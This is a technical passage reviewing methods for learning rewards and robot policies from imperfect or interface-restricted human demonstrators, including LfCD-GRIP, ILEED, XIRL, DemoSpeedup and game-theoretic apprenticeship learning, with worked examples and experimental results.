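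The figures are the gap of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Intersecting sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Intersecting sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

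With a single demonstrator the two set-ups are identical, so the difference between 0.389 and 0.428 shows roughly how much results vary by chance. The improvement with 20 demonstrators is far larger. When each demonstrator knew only one portal, quality never rose, so the drop to 0.043 must have come from coverage.

The maximum entropy method barely improved because 19 of every 20 demonstrators walked past any given portal. For example, if nine careless people always choose the worse of two actions and one careful person chooses the better action 99% of the time, the better action makes up only about 10% of all choices. A learner that assumes everyone is equally reliable then infers that the better action is worse. Kim and colleagues prove that enough careless people also mislead a maximum entropy learner that assumes they are less reliable, if it fixes each person's assumed reliability in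 advance. Intersecting the sets avoids this. If the careful person's declared maximum is 0.01, the worse action can appear better by at most about 0.01, however many careless people join.

A uniform reward would get a perfect score of 0 despite being useless. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that most separates the demonstrators' average return from that of a baseline policy they assume is much worse, such as acting at random. The result is evidence for the intersection and this selection rule together.

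### Five tools

They also tried an approximate version on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model had to answer arithmetic questions with one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever the answer needed another.

The researchers compared a fully correct answer with a copy containing one wrong tool name, and counted how often the learned reward scored the correct answer higher. They did not train a model to answer questions using that reward. They chose this win rate as a proxy because measuring the suboptimality gap would have required another round of training and would have depended on the scale of the scores. The average win rate was 0.702, compared with 0.323 for maximum entropy and 0.5 for guessing.

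The win rate was 0.637 with one demonstrator and 0.752 with five, so most of the lead did not come from combining people. Some of it may have come from the baseline, an answer consisting only of placeholders, which gave the new method an example of bad behaviour that the maximum entropy method did not use. Ranking nearly correct answers is also an easier test than optimising a reward. Tien and colleagues' robots failed badly with rewards that ranked more than 90% of test pairs correctly.

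### False bounds and shared limits

The designer has to supply the maximum gaps, and a false one can mislead the learner without warning. Suppose the walkers dislike the second shortcut, and the person who took it did not know what it was like. That person's real gap is 10. If the designer declares 3, the learner rules out the true reward and keeps only "dislikes neither". It then takes both shortcuts and loses 7 compared with taking the first alone. The error is easier to notice if the walkers dislike neither shortcut and the designer declares 2 for both demonstrators, because then no candidate survives.

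When the maximums are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high values and lowering them while checking performance on held-out data. A designer who doesn't know the reward may have no way to measure that performance. In the portal experiment, Kim and colleagues set the maximum to 0.1 for every demonstrator, including the one who knew all 20 portals.

Even when the maximums are correct and nearly exact, many rewards usually remain possible. Comparisons between demonstrators can help, as rankings do, because knowing that one person outperforms another by at least some amount rules out the uniform reward.

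Coverage fails when all demonstrators share a limit. A reward that gives the same amount to every action someone has tried, and nothing to any other action, makes every demonstrator optimal, so demonstrations can never rule it out. Therefore, no number of demonstrators can prove that an untried action is worth taking. On the 3 by 3 grid, a thousand people who can move only right or down could determine the penalty for entering the centre but would reveal nothing about diagonal steps. Operators who all use the same joystick have the same problem, however much their skills differ.

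One remedy for leftover ambiguity, an optional penalty proposed by Kim and colleagues, would make this worse. The penalty makes combinations of state and action look less desirable if nobody has tried them. This is sensible if someone would already have tried the action were it good. But if the interface ruled the action out, the penalty makes the interface's limit part of the reward.

A common interface also loosens the constraints on the reward. If the best available policy includes moves that only the robot can make, every demonstrator falls short of it by at least the loss the interface causes. The declared maximum shortfalls have to cover this loss, and larger maximums exclude fewer rewards.

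### Estimating each person's skill

Other methods estimate each demonstrator's skill from the demonstrations instead of requiring it as input. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih et al., 2022) gives the example of a large collection of chess games in which the learner knows who played each game but not how skilled the players are. Its method, ILEED, learns a policy and estimates each demonstrator's skill at the same time, without inferring a reward.

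Skill can vary with the state, so one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. With a finite set of actions A, a demonstrator with skill ρ in some state (here a number between 0 and 1, not an occupancy measure) takes action a with probability

ρ · π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|

where π\* is the optimal policy. With skill 1 the person acts optimally, and with skill 0 they choose at random. The learner looks for the policy and the skills that make the recordings most probable. In robot control, grid tasks and chess endgames, ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average gain of 7% and a largest gain of 60%.

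The recordings alone may not be enough to determine the demonstrators' skill. Suppose the optimal policy goes left 80% of the time and right otherwise. Demonstrators with skills of 0.5 and 0.9 then go left 65% and 77% of the time. They would behave the same way if the optimal policy always went left and their skills were 0.3 and 0.54, because multiplying every skill by 0.6 offsets the change in the policy.

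Beliaev and colleagues show that links between states can rule this out. In their model, each state draws on its own weighted mix of underlying abilities. If carrying a tray draws on balance and grip, and other states reveal each person's balance and grip separately, the learner cannot lower its estimate of everyone's tray-carrying skill to fit a different policy. With more demonstrators, another set of skills is less likely to fit by coincidence. The proof assumes that the learner already knows which abilities each state requires and that everyone visits every state.

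It also assumes that mistakes are random. Under the formula, anyone with skill above 0 takes the optimal policy's most likely action more often than any other, so it would treat the coffee user's constant tilt as correct. The 20 portals would cause a similar problem. If skill can vary freely between states, the likelihood is highest when the 19 people who walk past a portal are treated as experts there and the one who uses it is treated as acting at random.

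*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends the approach to learning rewards, using a method called IRLEED. In simulations with demonstrators who varied in precision and accuracy, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum entropy IRL.

### Telling good actions from bad by who took them

Pan and colleagues' method keeps updating its estimates as the policy trains, and it allows for mistakes that are not random. It treats each person's recordings as a mixture of optimal behaviour and some unknown suboptimal behaviour that is the same for everyone, with only the proportions differing between people.

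The learner first trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. Suppose two demonstrators provide equal amounts of data, and 90% of the first one's pairs are optimal but only 10% of the second one's are. An optimal pair then comes from the first demonstrator with probability 90%, and a suboptimal pair with probability 10%, so the classifier's prediction indicates the pair's quality. If half of each demonstrator's pairs were optimal, the classifier would assign both demonstrators a probability of 50% for every pair, which would give no information about quality. The learner can therefore identify skill only if the demonstrators differ in it. The method also needs some pairs that are certainly optimal and some that are certainly not.

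These conditions still allow a reversed solution that swaps good and bad, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner. Pan and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by asking an expert to check five pairs, though one pair worked about as well.

They tested the method on recordings from six simulated demonstrators, whose share of optimal pairs ranged from 10% to 90%. These were the returns:

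| Robot | Cloning | ILEED | Pan and colleagues | Adversarial imitation of the optimal pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Two-legged runner | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 | 294 |
| Two-legged walker | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 |

ILEED did no better than cloning on two of the four robots, as one might expect when the bad actions come from a half-trained policy rather than random noise. But the comparison is uneven, because ILEED learns only from recordings while the new method also interacts with the environment. ILEED's best policy for the swimmer scored 345, but selecting it from the others required the true reward.

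When the optimal share ranged only from 5% to 15%, the method ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated their skill. For the walker, it estimated 18% to 29%. Practice in the environment corrected most of the resulting mistakes, and the four-legged robot still earned 5,932.

That figure relied on information a user would rarely have. While the policy trains, the method treats a fixed share of the recordings as optimal, and the researchers set that share to the true average of 10%. At 20%, the return fell to 1,757, while at 5% it was 5,888, so a low guess is much safer than a high one. Every simulated demonstrator also had some pairs from a fully trained policy. The method could find good actions among bad ones, but the experiment did not test whether it could help when an interface prevents everyone from taking the good actions.

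## Learning from demonstrations given through a restrictive interface

If every operator uses the same joystick, comparing operators cannot show what the robot could do without it. Li and colleagues study this case with a competent operator who can move the arm along only one axis at a time. They assume the operator always reaches the right goal, but not that the route is worth copying, so the robot should pursue the same goal and find its own route.

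Their method is LfCD-GRIP (learning from constrained demonstrations with goal-proximity reward interpolation). It fixes an older method that measured progress the same way but discouraged shortcuts.

### A reward for getting closer to the goal

The older method comes from 2021, when Lee, Szot and colleagues, in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, proposed rewarding a robot for progress. In a successful demonstration of T steps, the state at step t is T − t steps from the end. Its goal proximity is

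f(sₜ) = δ^(T−t)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.95, the goal has a proximity of 1, a state ten steps earlier has 0.60, and a state 32 steps earlier has 0.19. A neural network learns to predict these values from the state alone. Each step the robot takes then earns the gain in proximity:

R(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = f(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ)

This formula does not include the action, so a diagonal move that the joystick never allowed gets the same reward as any other way of getting from the first state to the second. Demonstrations alone do not reveal the rewards of actions the interface does not allow, so the formula relies on the assumption that an action affects the reward only through the state it leads to.

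A network trained only on demonstrations may assign far too high a proximity to states absent from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning would steer the robot towards them. To guard against this, Lee and colleagues train the network to output zero for every state the robot visits during its own practice, even on successful runs. They also train five networks and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever their outputs differ.

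A state that occurs in both the demonstrations and the robot's practice has two conflicting targets. If it is equally common in both, the network learns the average, δ^(T−t)/2, so states on the demonstrated route keep about half their proximity. A state that occurs only in practice has a target of zero.

These precautions suited Lee and colleagues' problem, in which the robot has the same actions as the demonstrator but faces new starting points and goals. In a building with four rooms, the demonstrations covered only a quarter of the possible starts and goals. The robot still reached the goal almost every time, while a cloned policy reached it about 60% of the time. But when a robot has more actions than its demonstrator, its best shortcuts run through states that no demonstration contains, and both precautions discourage it from entering those states.

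### Interpolating between familiar states

Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated route while exploring, crosses unfamiliar ground, and rejoins the route nearer the goal. The network already has reliable proximities for the states where the robot left and returned. Li and colleagues use these two values to fill in the proximities of the states in between.

The method first estimates which predictions are reliable using dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time the network makes a prediction. It runs the network K times on the same state and computes the variance of the K predictions. For example, predictions of 0.80, 0.82, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.83 have a variance of 0.0002, while predictions of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.058. The method treats the predictions for a state as reliable if their variance is below the largest variance found among the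 demonstrated states.

Low variance shows that the outputs agree, but they could all be wrong. A network that has thoroughly learned to output zero for some state will output zero on every pass. The threshold also depends only on the least certain demonstrated state, so one odd recording could make the test too lenient.

When a stretch of the robot's own trajectory begins and ends in trusted states, the method converts the proximities at both ends into steps remaining, ρ = log f / log δ. It then spreads the difference evenly over the stretch. At step t of a stretch that lasts T′ steps, the target is

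f̂ₜ = δ^(ρ_start + (t/T′) · (ρ_end − ρ_start))

For example, suppose the robot starts 32 steps from the goal along the demonstrated route and finds a 24-step shortcut. After 12 steps it is halfway along the shortcut, so the network's target there corresponds to 16 steps remaining, or a proximity of 0.44. The older method would have trained the network towards zero at that point.

The full procedure is:

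1. Train the proximity network on the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot act with its current policy and record its runs.
3. Use dropout to find the trusted states in those runs.
4. Interpolate targets between pairs of trusted states.
5. Update the proximity network.
6. Reward each recorded step with its gain in proximity and improve the policy by reinforcement learning.
7. Repeat from step 2.

The network's loss in step 5 has three parts:

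L = E_demo[(f(sₜ) − δ^(T−t))²] + E_between[(f(sₜ) − yₜ)²] + E_rest[f(sₜ)²]

The first average runs over demonstrated states, the second over states between trusted endpoints, and the third over all other states the robot visited. The target yₜ is always zero at first. The probability of zero then falls steadily until yₜ is always the interpolated value f̂ₜ. This delay matters because early interpolations depend on a poorly trained network. A version without the delay never learned to complete a task in which an arm had to pick up an object.

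### Why discounting is needed to reward speed

The proximity reward is potential shaping with γ = 1, applied to a task with no other reward. Without discounting, the gains along a run therefore cancel:

Σ [f(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ)] = f(s_T) − f(s₀)

All runs from the same start to the goal therefore have the same total reward, however long they take. Li and colleagues write the objective for this reward without a discount, although they include one in their general statement of the problem. Lee and colleagues include a discount in their objective. Taken literally, the undiscounted objective gives the robot no reason to move faster than it must to reach the goal before the episode ends.

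With a discount factor γ below 1, an early gain is worth more than a late one. The table shows the effect of discounting on a demonstrated route of 32 steps and a 24-step shortcut, with δ = 0.95 and, for illustration, γ = 0.99. The figures are for a network that has learned its targets exactly and a shortcut that meets the demonstrated route only at the two ends.

| Route | Steps | Total without discounting | Total with γ = 0.99 |
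|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated route | 32 | 0.806 | 0.664 |
| Shortcut, unfamiliar states at zero | 24 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Shortcut, interpolated | 24 | 0.806 | 0.697 |
| Roundabout route, interpolated | 40 | 0.806 | 0.633 |

If the unfamiliar states have zero proximity, the robot loses 0.194 on its first step and recovers it only at the end, when it is worth less. This delay makes the shortcut worse than the demonstrated route. Halving all the proximities, as the older method tends to do on the demonstrated route, does not change the order. Interpolation makes the shortcut the best of the four.

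As the last row shows, interpolation assigns steady progress to any path between two trusted states, even one that wanders, so it does not favour short routes by itself. The 40-step path ranks last among the interpolated and demonstrated routes because of discounting.

A more obvious way to encourage speed is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every step. Li and colleagues added such a penalty to the older method in a maze. Penalties of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per step gave average runs of 119, 111 and 112 steps, compared with 112 without a penalty and 101 for LfCD-GRIP. A penalty discourages long runs, but unfamiliar states still receive low rewards. In tasks that end on failure, it can also teach a robot to fail quickly. The experiment covered only one maze, so a well-chosen penalty might still work elsewhere.

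### Experiments with restricted demonstrators

The simplest test used a grid like the small one described earlier, but with 19 by 19 cells. The demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right, and gave a single demonstration of 32 steps along the top and down the right-hand side. The learner could also move diagonally, so its shortest route took 24 steps. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps, while every other method averaged more than the demonstrator's 32.

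The result held for several values of δ, but it was more sensitive to other settings. With three dropout passes instead of five, the average rose to 29.5 steps. With ten rounds of initial training on the demonstration instead of two, it rose to 33.5, and the advantage over the demonstrator disappeared.

In the second test, a point moved through a maze by accelerating in two dimensions. The demonstrator's acceleration was at most a tenth of the learner's in each direction. The comparison included GAIL, which is Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation method, and GAIfO, a variant that matches changes of state without seeing the demonstrator's actions:

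| Method | Success rate | Actions outside the demonstrator's range |
|---|---|---|
| LfCD-GRIP | 100% | 100% |
| GAIL | 69% | 71% |
| GAIfO | 51% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 12% | 69% |

GAIL and cloning both went outside the demonstrator's range of actions about 70% of the time, although Li and colleagues say these methods favour the demonstrator's kind of action. GAIfO did so constantly and still failed on about half of its runs. The robot evidently had little difficulty using the extra actions, but it also needed a reward that guided where it went with them.

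The demonstrator averaged 264 steps to cross the maze, the older proximity method took 113, and LfCD-GRIP took about 100. The older method already rewarded progress instead of copying actions, so most of the improvement over the demonstrator came from that change. Interpolation shortened the runs by about another 11%. It mattered much more on the grid, where the better route ran through entirely different cells.

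Li and colleagues also tested robot arms that pick up or push an object, with demonstrators limited to between a twentieth and a tenth of the learner's range of motion. LfCD-GRIP had the shortest average runs in these tasks too. When they restricted the demonstrator in the pushing task more severely, cloning and the older proximity method did much worse, but LfCD-GRIP did not. Its advantage largely disappeared when the demonstrator and learner had the same limits.

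All these averages count a failed run as lasting the maximum time, so run length alone does not show whether a method scored badly because it was slow or because it failed.

SSRR, which infers a reward from how quickly added noise harms performance, failed to learn a successful policy from the restricted pushing demonstrations. According to Li and colleagues, methods for imperfect demonstrators generally have this difficulty because they assume that the data contains good behaviour for the learner to find. But a competent operator using a restrictive joystick produces consistent data that never includes the best behaviour.

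In the last test, human demonstrators gave 550 demonstrations of picking up a cube in simulation, using a game controller whose buttons each moved the arm along one axis or worked the gripper. The learner could move the arm along all three axes at once. It practised in simulation, and Li and colleagues then transferred its policy to a real arm.

On the real arm, the cloned policy took about 100 seconds to lift the cube and LfCD-GRIP took about 12. (The abstract of the conference version by Li and colleagues gives 11 seconds.) The other methods had failed to learn the task in simulation. These results are good evidence that the robot can discard the pauses and right angles that an interface adds. However, the task was easy. The cube started in one of three fixed places, the gripper always pointed down, and the robot received the cube's position directly instead of finding it with a camera.

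### Detours that the operator chose

LfCD-GRIP keeps only the destination of the operator's route and lets the robot change the rest. This is appropriate if the joystick caused the detour, but if the operator was deliberately avoiding something, the robot will go through it.

An operator might steer a robot carrying a full cup around an open laptop, either because the joystick forced that path or to protect the laptop. During practice, the robot tries the straight line and reaches a familiar state near the goal. Both ends of the stretch over the laptop pass the confidence test, so the states between them receive interpolated proximities, and the shorter path receives more reward. The test checks only whether the network's predictions are steady, not whether the operator would have permitted the route.

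The small grid with a disliked centre has the same outcome. The centre receives a proximity of 0.90, halfway between the start and the goal, and a learner with diagonal moves goes straight through it.

Lee and colleagues' older method would have been safer in this case, because it treats states that the demonstrator never visited as undesirable, although this also makes it reject useful shortcuts. Li and colleagues' method allows those shortcuts but ignores deliberate avoidance. A designer who knows that the joystick moves one axis at a time has a reason to prefer Li and colleagues' method for right-angled paths through empty space. But the joystick does not explain a wide loop around a laptop, so the designer would have to mark such areas as forbidden or ask the operator about them.

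None of the experiments could have exposed this problem. The demonstrators in the grid, maze and arm tasks were trying to reach the goal efficiently, and those tasks contained nothing that a demonstrator could pass through but would want to avoid.

An operator might also move slowly on purpose because the object is fragile, and a reward for progress would teach the robot to go faster. For the two tasks in which simulated arms pick up and push objects, Li and colleagues left velocity out of the state because this improved learning. A reward computed from such a state cannot distinguish a gentle approach from a violent one unless the object ends up somewhere different.

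The method also needs demonstrations that finish properly, so it suits an interface that only slows the operator down, but not one that spoils the result. Every recording of the coffee user, for example, ends with coffee missing from the cup. If the amount of coffee is part of the state, the network assigns a proximity of 1 to a partly empty cup on the table. A full cup on the table would be unfamiliar, and its target would stay at zero unless the network became confident about it for some other reason.

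Li and colleagues restrict the method to tasks with a clearly defined goal state. Progress has no obvious meaning for a robot that has to keep a room tidy or hold a conversation partner's attention. They add that a single measure of progress may not work across tasks whose goals differ in meaning.

### Learning progress from other bodies

A body can restrict actions, just as a joystick can. A person may scoop up five pens in one hand, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper has to move them one at a time. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) look for a measure of progress that works for both.

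Their method needs videos of different bodies completing the same task, without any record of actions. It trains a network φ that turns each video frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which frames at the same stage of the task should be close together. Nobody labels the stages. The method instead uses a round trip between two videos:

1. Take frame t of the first video and compare its embedding with every frame of the second.
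2. Average the second video's embeddings, with the most weight on the closest ones.
3. Find which frame of the first video is closest to that average, again by weighting all the frames.
4. Adjust the network to reduce (μ − t)², where μ is the average frame number reached in step 3.

If frame 40 shows the first object entering the target area, its match in the other video should show the same event. Matching that frame back to the first video then leads to about frame 40. A network that uses only the body's shape would find poor matches in videos of other bodies, and matching back would often lead to the wrong frame.

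Once the network is trained, the reward for a state is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where g is the average embedding of the videos' last frames and κ is a scaling constant. Unlike Li and colleagues' reward, this one scores the distance itself instead of the change in distance. The terms do not cancel, so every extra step spent far from the goal lowers the total, and the robot has an incentive to be quick even without discounting.

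Zakka and colleagues built a simulated sweeping task in which an agent must push three objects into a target area. The agent could be a long, medium or short stick, or a gripper with two arms. The long stick could sweep all the objects together and needed about 48 steps on average, while the gripper needed about 111. The researchers trained a reward on three of the bodies and used it to teach the fourth, repeating this with each body held out in turn. The held-out bodies learned the task with considerably less practice than they needed under other learned rewards.

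They also trained the reward on real videos of people pushing an object and used it to teach a simulated robot arm. The arm again needed less practice than with an earlier method that required people to match frames from the human and robot videos by hand. They did not train a policy on a real robot.

In these experiments, the agents trained only on similarity to the final frames. The researchers then used simulator records to check whether the objects had reached the target. This fairly tests whether the reward transfers, but it measures completion and does not show that a learner recovers preferences about how to do the task.

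In one example, a robot arm moved towards a drawer and collided with it without opening it. The simulator's reward stayed at zero, while the learned reward gave partial credit for approaching the drawer. Zakka and colleagues present this as an advantage, because partial credit helps an agent learn. However, the learned reward would be a poor description of what someone who wanted the drawer opened cares about.

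Videos of several bodies doing the same task can still separate some of the bodies' limits from the task itself. If a hand carries the pens together and a gripper carries them separately, neither strategy can define progress for both. But if every person in the videos walks round the same laptop, we can't tell from the embeddings whether the detour matters, and the reward does not explicitly require it. A new body could earn a high reward by taking any route that brings the picture closer to the final frame.

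### Running the demonstrated motions faster

Some interfaces mainly slow demonstrators down. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that even operators with more than 100 hours of experience could not control robot arms as fluently as their own hands. Operators often cannot see the whole scene or feel what the robot touches, and the equipment adds delays. If a demonstration is slow but its path is good, the robot can follow the same path faster.

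Simply playing a cloned policy's commands faster causes trouble. The arm lags behind its commands, so it reaches states that the policy did not see in training, and the policy's next plan may conflict with the last one. Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, combine four changes to deal with this:

- The policy learns to predict the positions the arm actually reached in the demonstrations instead of the positions the operator commanded. A more precise controller then tracks them.
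- Each new plan takes the end of the previous plan into account, unless the arm has drifted so far that the previous plan is a poor guide.
- The robot slows down for complicated movements and when the gripper opens or closes.
- It keeps executing the old plan while the policy computes the next one, and never runs so fast that it uses up its plan before the new one arrives.

In five simulated tasks, the system ran between 1.2 and 4 times as fast as the demonstrations. Its success rate was within about five percentage points of the cloned policy's success rate at normal speed. The speedup was smallest in a task that required precise fitting, where the robot spent much of its time in slow mode.

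On real robots, the researchers compared it with a cloned policy that simply ran faster. Both had a target of five times the normal speed, and each attempted every task ten times. The speeds below are relative to the demonstrations and count only successful attempts:

| Task | Success, simple speed-up | Success, SAIL | Speed, simple speed-up | Speed, SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 10% | 40% | 1.9× | 1.8× |
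| Wiping a board | 90% | 70% | 2.3× | 3.3× |
| Baking | 90% | 100% | 2.3× | 2.5× |
| Folding cloth | 10% | 30% | 2.1× | 2.2× |
| Plating fruit | 60% | 80% | 1.7× | 2.7× |
| Packing chicken | 40% | 90% | 1.3× | 2.3× |
| Serving with two arms | 40% | 70% | 1.4× | 2.4× |

The largest speed-up was on wiping, the only task where SAIL succeeded less often than the simple method. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues suspect that SAIL's stiff controller could not adjust to pressing on the board at high speed. In simulation, a fast-moving arm sometimes threw a can out of the workspace. Physical effects like these limit how much the speed of a motion can change without changing its result.

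DemoSpeedup shortens recorded demonstrations before training the final policy on them. Guo and colleagues first train a policy to imitate the original recordings and sample many actions from it at each moment. They assume that the movement needs precision where the samples agree, and that the operator had several acceptable options where the samples vary, as when moving an empty gripper through the air. They then shorten the varied parts more than the consistent ones.

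Across 11 simulated tasks, one type of cloned policy succeeded 77% of the time at normal speed. DemoSpeedup raised this to 82% while making the policy 2.1 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the original policy during execution lowered success to 69%. The DemoSpeedup policy could do better than the original because it made fewer decisions per task, giving it fewer chances to accumulate errors.

A simpler version of DemoSpeedup, which shortened every part of the recordings equally, succeeded nearly as often at moderate speeds. In a task of passing a cube between two arms, halving the recordings gave 80% success in 167 steps, while DemoSpeedup gave 81% in 121 steps. Shortening everything to a third gave 47% in 126 steps, so choosing which parts to shorten mattered mainly at higher speeds.

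On a real robot that sorted yoghurt bottles, DemoSpeedup cut the average time from 57 to 20 seconds, with 31 successes in 40 attempts instead of 29. The benefit was clearest when the task became faster. After the researchers doubled the speed of a conveyor belt, one policy succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts when trained on the original recordings and in 16 of 30 when trained on shortened ones.

When the interface affects how much demonstrations vary, variation may not be a reliable sign that a movement needs little precision. Someone struggling to keep a cup level may make different corrections each time, and DemoSpeedup could treat that difficult stretch as unimportant and speed it up. A joystick that permits only one way of moving could have the opposite effect, because the operator's consistency would make an unnecessary right angle look like careful work.

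Both methods assume that the demonstrated path achieves the task and that finishing sooner is better, rather than inferring what the operator wants. The researchers count completed tasks and measure the time. Because both methods start from the demonstrated motions, neither is designed to discover a new route. If a joystick produced a staircase-shaped path, they would mostly move the arm along it faster, whereas LfCD-GRIP could replace it with a diagonal.

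### Improving a cloned policy through practice

A robot can also start from a cloned policy and keep training on its own attempts. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind that made robots 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as their demonstrations, with some drop in success rate. Those robots trained with rewards that designers wrote for each task.

Such a reward can include things the demonstrations leave out. For the coffee user, a designer could deduct points for every spill and every pass over the laptop, and a robot with enough skill could then learn to avoid both. But the designer would have to know about the laptop and decide how much a spill matters compared with a delay, which is work that learning from demonstration was supposed to spare them.

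Newer systems try to learn a measure of progress that covers many tasks. Li and colleagues cite ReWiND (2025) and Robometer (2026), which draw on large collections of robot data or on pretrained models that combine images and language. A broad dataset might show robots going around laptops in other homes, which would supply some of the common sense that one operator's recordings lack. But it would not show whether this operator made this detour because of the laptop or the joystick.

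## Outperforming demonstrators when the good direction of each feature is known

A designer may not know how many seconds of delay a spill is worth, but they can usually say that spills and delays are both bad. If a robot then carries the coffee faster than the user did in the demonstration and spills less, the user should prefer the robot's performance however they weigh speed against spills. The robot has outperformed the demonstrator without identifying the demonstrator's reward.

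On the 3 by 3 grid, suppose the designer knows that the reward depends only on the number of steps and the number of visits to the centre, and that increasing either never increases the reward. The demonstrator walks along the edge, taking four steps and avoiding the centre. A learner that can move diagonally can avoid the centre in three steps, which is at least as good under every reward consistent with the designer's knowledge. Demonstrations alone could not rule out a reward of −20 for each diagonal step, but the designer's knowledge does, because it implies that the direction of a step doesn't affect the reward.

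### A game against the worst possible weights

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) turned this kind of knowledge into an algorithm. Like Abbeel and Ng, Syed and Schapire assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They add that no weight is negative and that the weights sum to 1, so the designer has to define each feature in such a way that more of it is good. An imaginary opponent then picks the weights that make the learner look worst beside the demonstrator, and the learner picks the policy that does best against this opponent:

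v\* = max over policies ψ of min over weights w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ(demonstrator)]

Here μ is the vector of feature expectations. The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest. Suppose the demonstrator averages 8 minutes and 6 spills. A learner that takes 5 minutes and spills 3 times leads by 3 on both features, so its worst-case advantage is 3. A learner that takes 4 minutes and spills 5 times leads by 4 on time and 1 on spills, so its worst-case advantage is 1.

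The value v\* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then choose the best policy for those weights, which earns at least as much as the demonstrator's. This argument still works when the learner has extra actions, as long as it can also do everything the demonstrator can.

Syed and Schapire find the policy by repetition. Their algorithm starts with equal weights, computes the best policy for them, and compares that policy with the demonstrator feature by feature. It then shifts weight towards the features on which the policy did worst and repeats. The result is an equal mixture of all the policies it has computed. With probability at least 1 − δ,

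return(learner) ≥ return(demonstrator) + v\* − ε

Unlike the bound for feature matching, this one sets no upper limit on the learner's return. For k features, it requires enough rounds and at least

m ≥ 2 · ln(2k/δ) / (ε′ · (1 − γ))²

demonstrations, where ε′ is a third of what remains of ε after subtracting various approximation errors. With three features, γ = 0.9 and no approximation errors, returns lie between −10 and 10, and guaranteeing ε = 1 with 95% confidence takes about 8,600 demonstrations. Doubling the number of features raises this only to about 9,900.

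In a driving simulator, the designer specified that speed was good and that collisions and leaving the road were bad. One demonstrator drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. The learner drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit cars and left the road. Using this second driver's demonstrations, the learner drove at medium speed, stayed on the road and had no collisions.

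The algorithm also runs without any demonstrations, by comparing the learner with a demonstrator whose features are all zero. In the simulator, the learner then drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road, as it had with the bad demonstrator. The bad driver's recordings apparently contributed nothing, and the good driving came from the designer's three declarations.

A designer who is unsure of a feature's direction can include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, any departure from the demonstrator counts as a loss under some permitted weights, so the value v\* is zero and the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

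### Beating each demonstration instead of the average

A learner can beat the demonstrators' average on every feature without beating any single demonstrator on every feature. Suppose one demonstration takes 10 minutes with 4 spills, and another takes 6 minutes with 8 spills. The average is 8 minutes with 6 spills. A learner that takes 7 minutes with 5 spills beats the average on both features, but it spills more than the first demonstrator and takes longer than the second.

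*Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter aim based on Pareto dominance. Behaviour ξ dominates a demonstration ξ̃ if its cost is no higher on any feature. Its total cost is then no higher under any non-negative feature weights. These weights can differ between demonstrations, so the demonstrators do not have to agree on how bad a spill is.

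Because no behaviour may dominate every demonstration, the learner minimises a penalty called subdominance, which measures how far it is from doing so by a margin:

subdom(ξ, ξ̃) = Σₖ max(0, αₖ · (fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)) + βₖ)

Here fₖ is the total cost on feature k, αₖ is a positive weight and βₖ sets the margin. With every α and β equal to 1, the learner avoids a penalty only if it beats the demonstration by at least 1 on each feature:

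| Learner's time and spills | Penalty against (10, 4) | Penalty against (6, 8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6), the target of feature matching | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (7, 5) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (5, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, for example, the learner finishes 2 minutes faster than the 10-minute demonstration, which adds no penalty, but spills two more times, which adds a penalty of 2 + 1 = 3.

Bad demonstrations do little harm. Adding one at (20, 20) moves the average to about (12, 10.7), which gives feature matching a worse target, but the penalty for (5, 3) stays at zero. Only demonstrations that the learner has not yet beaten by the full margin affect the result. Ziebart and colleagues call these support vectors, by analogy with support vector machines. They prove that if s of the N training demonstrations are support vectors, the learner will on average dominate at least a share 1 −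 s/N of new demonstrations from the same source. With 20 support vectors among 100 demonstrations, that share is 80%.

In an experiment by Ziebart and colleagues, 20 people moved a computer cursor to targets on a screen. The six cost features were squared position, velocity and acceleration, each measured along and across the line to the target. The researchers searched for cost weights whose best trajectory had the least subdominance. The resulting trajectories dominated 78% of the held-out demonstrations, compared with 50% for maximum entropy IRL. Removing the slowest training demonstrations raised the figure for maximum entropy IRL to 72%. Dominance was measured on the same six features that the new method trains on, so the score favours that method. The researchers also did not ask participants which cursor they would rather use.

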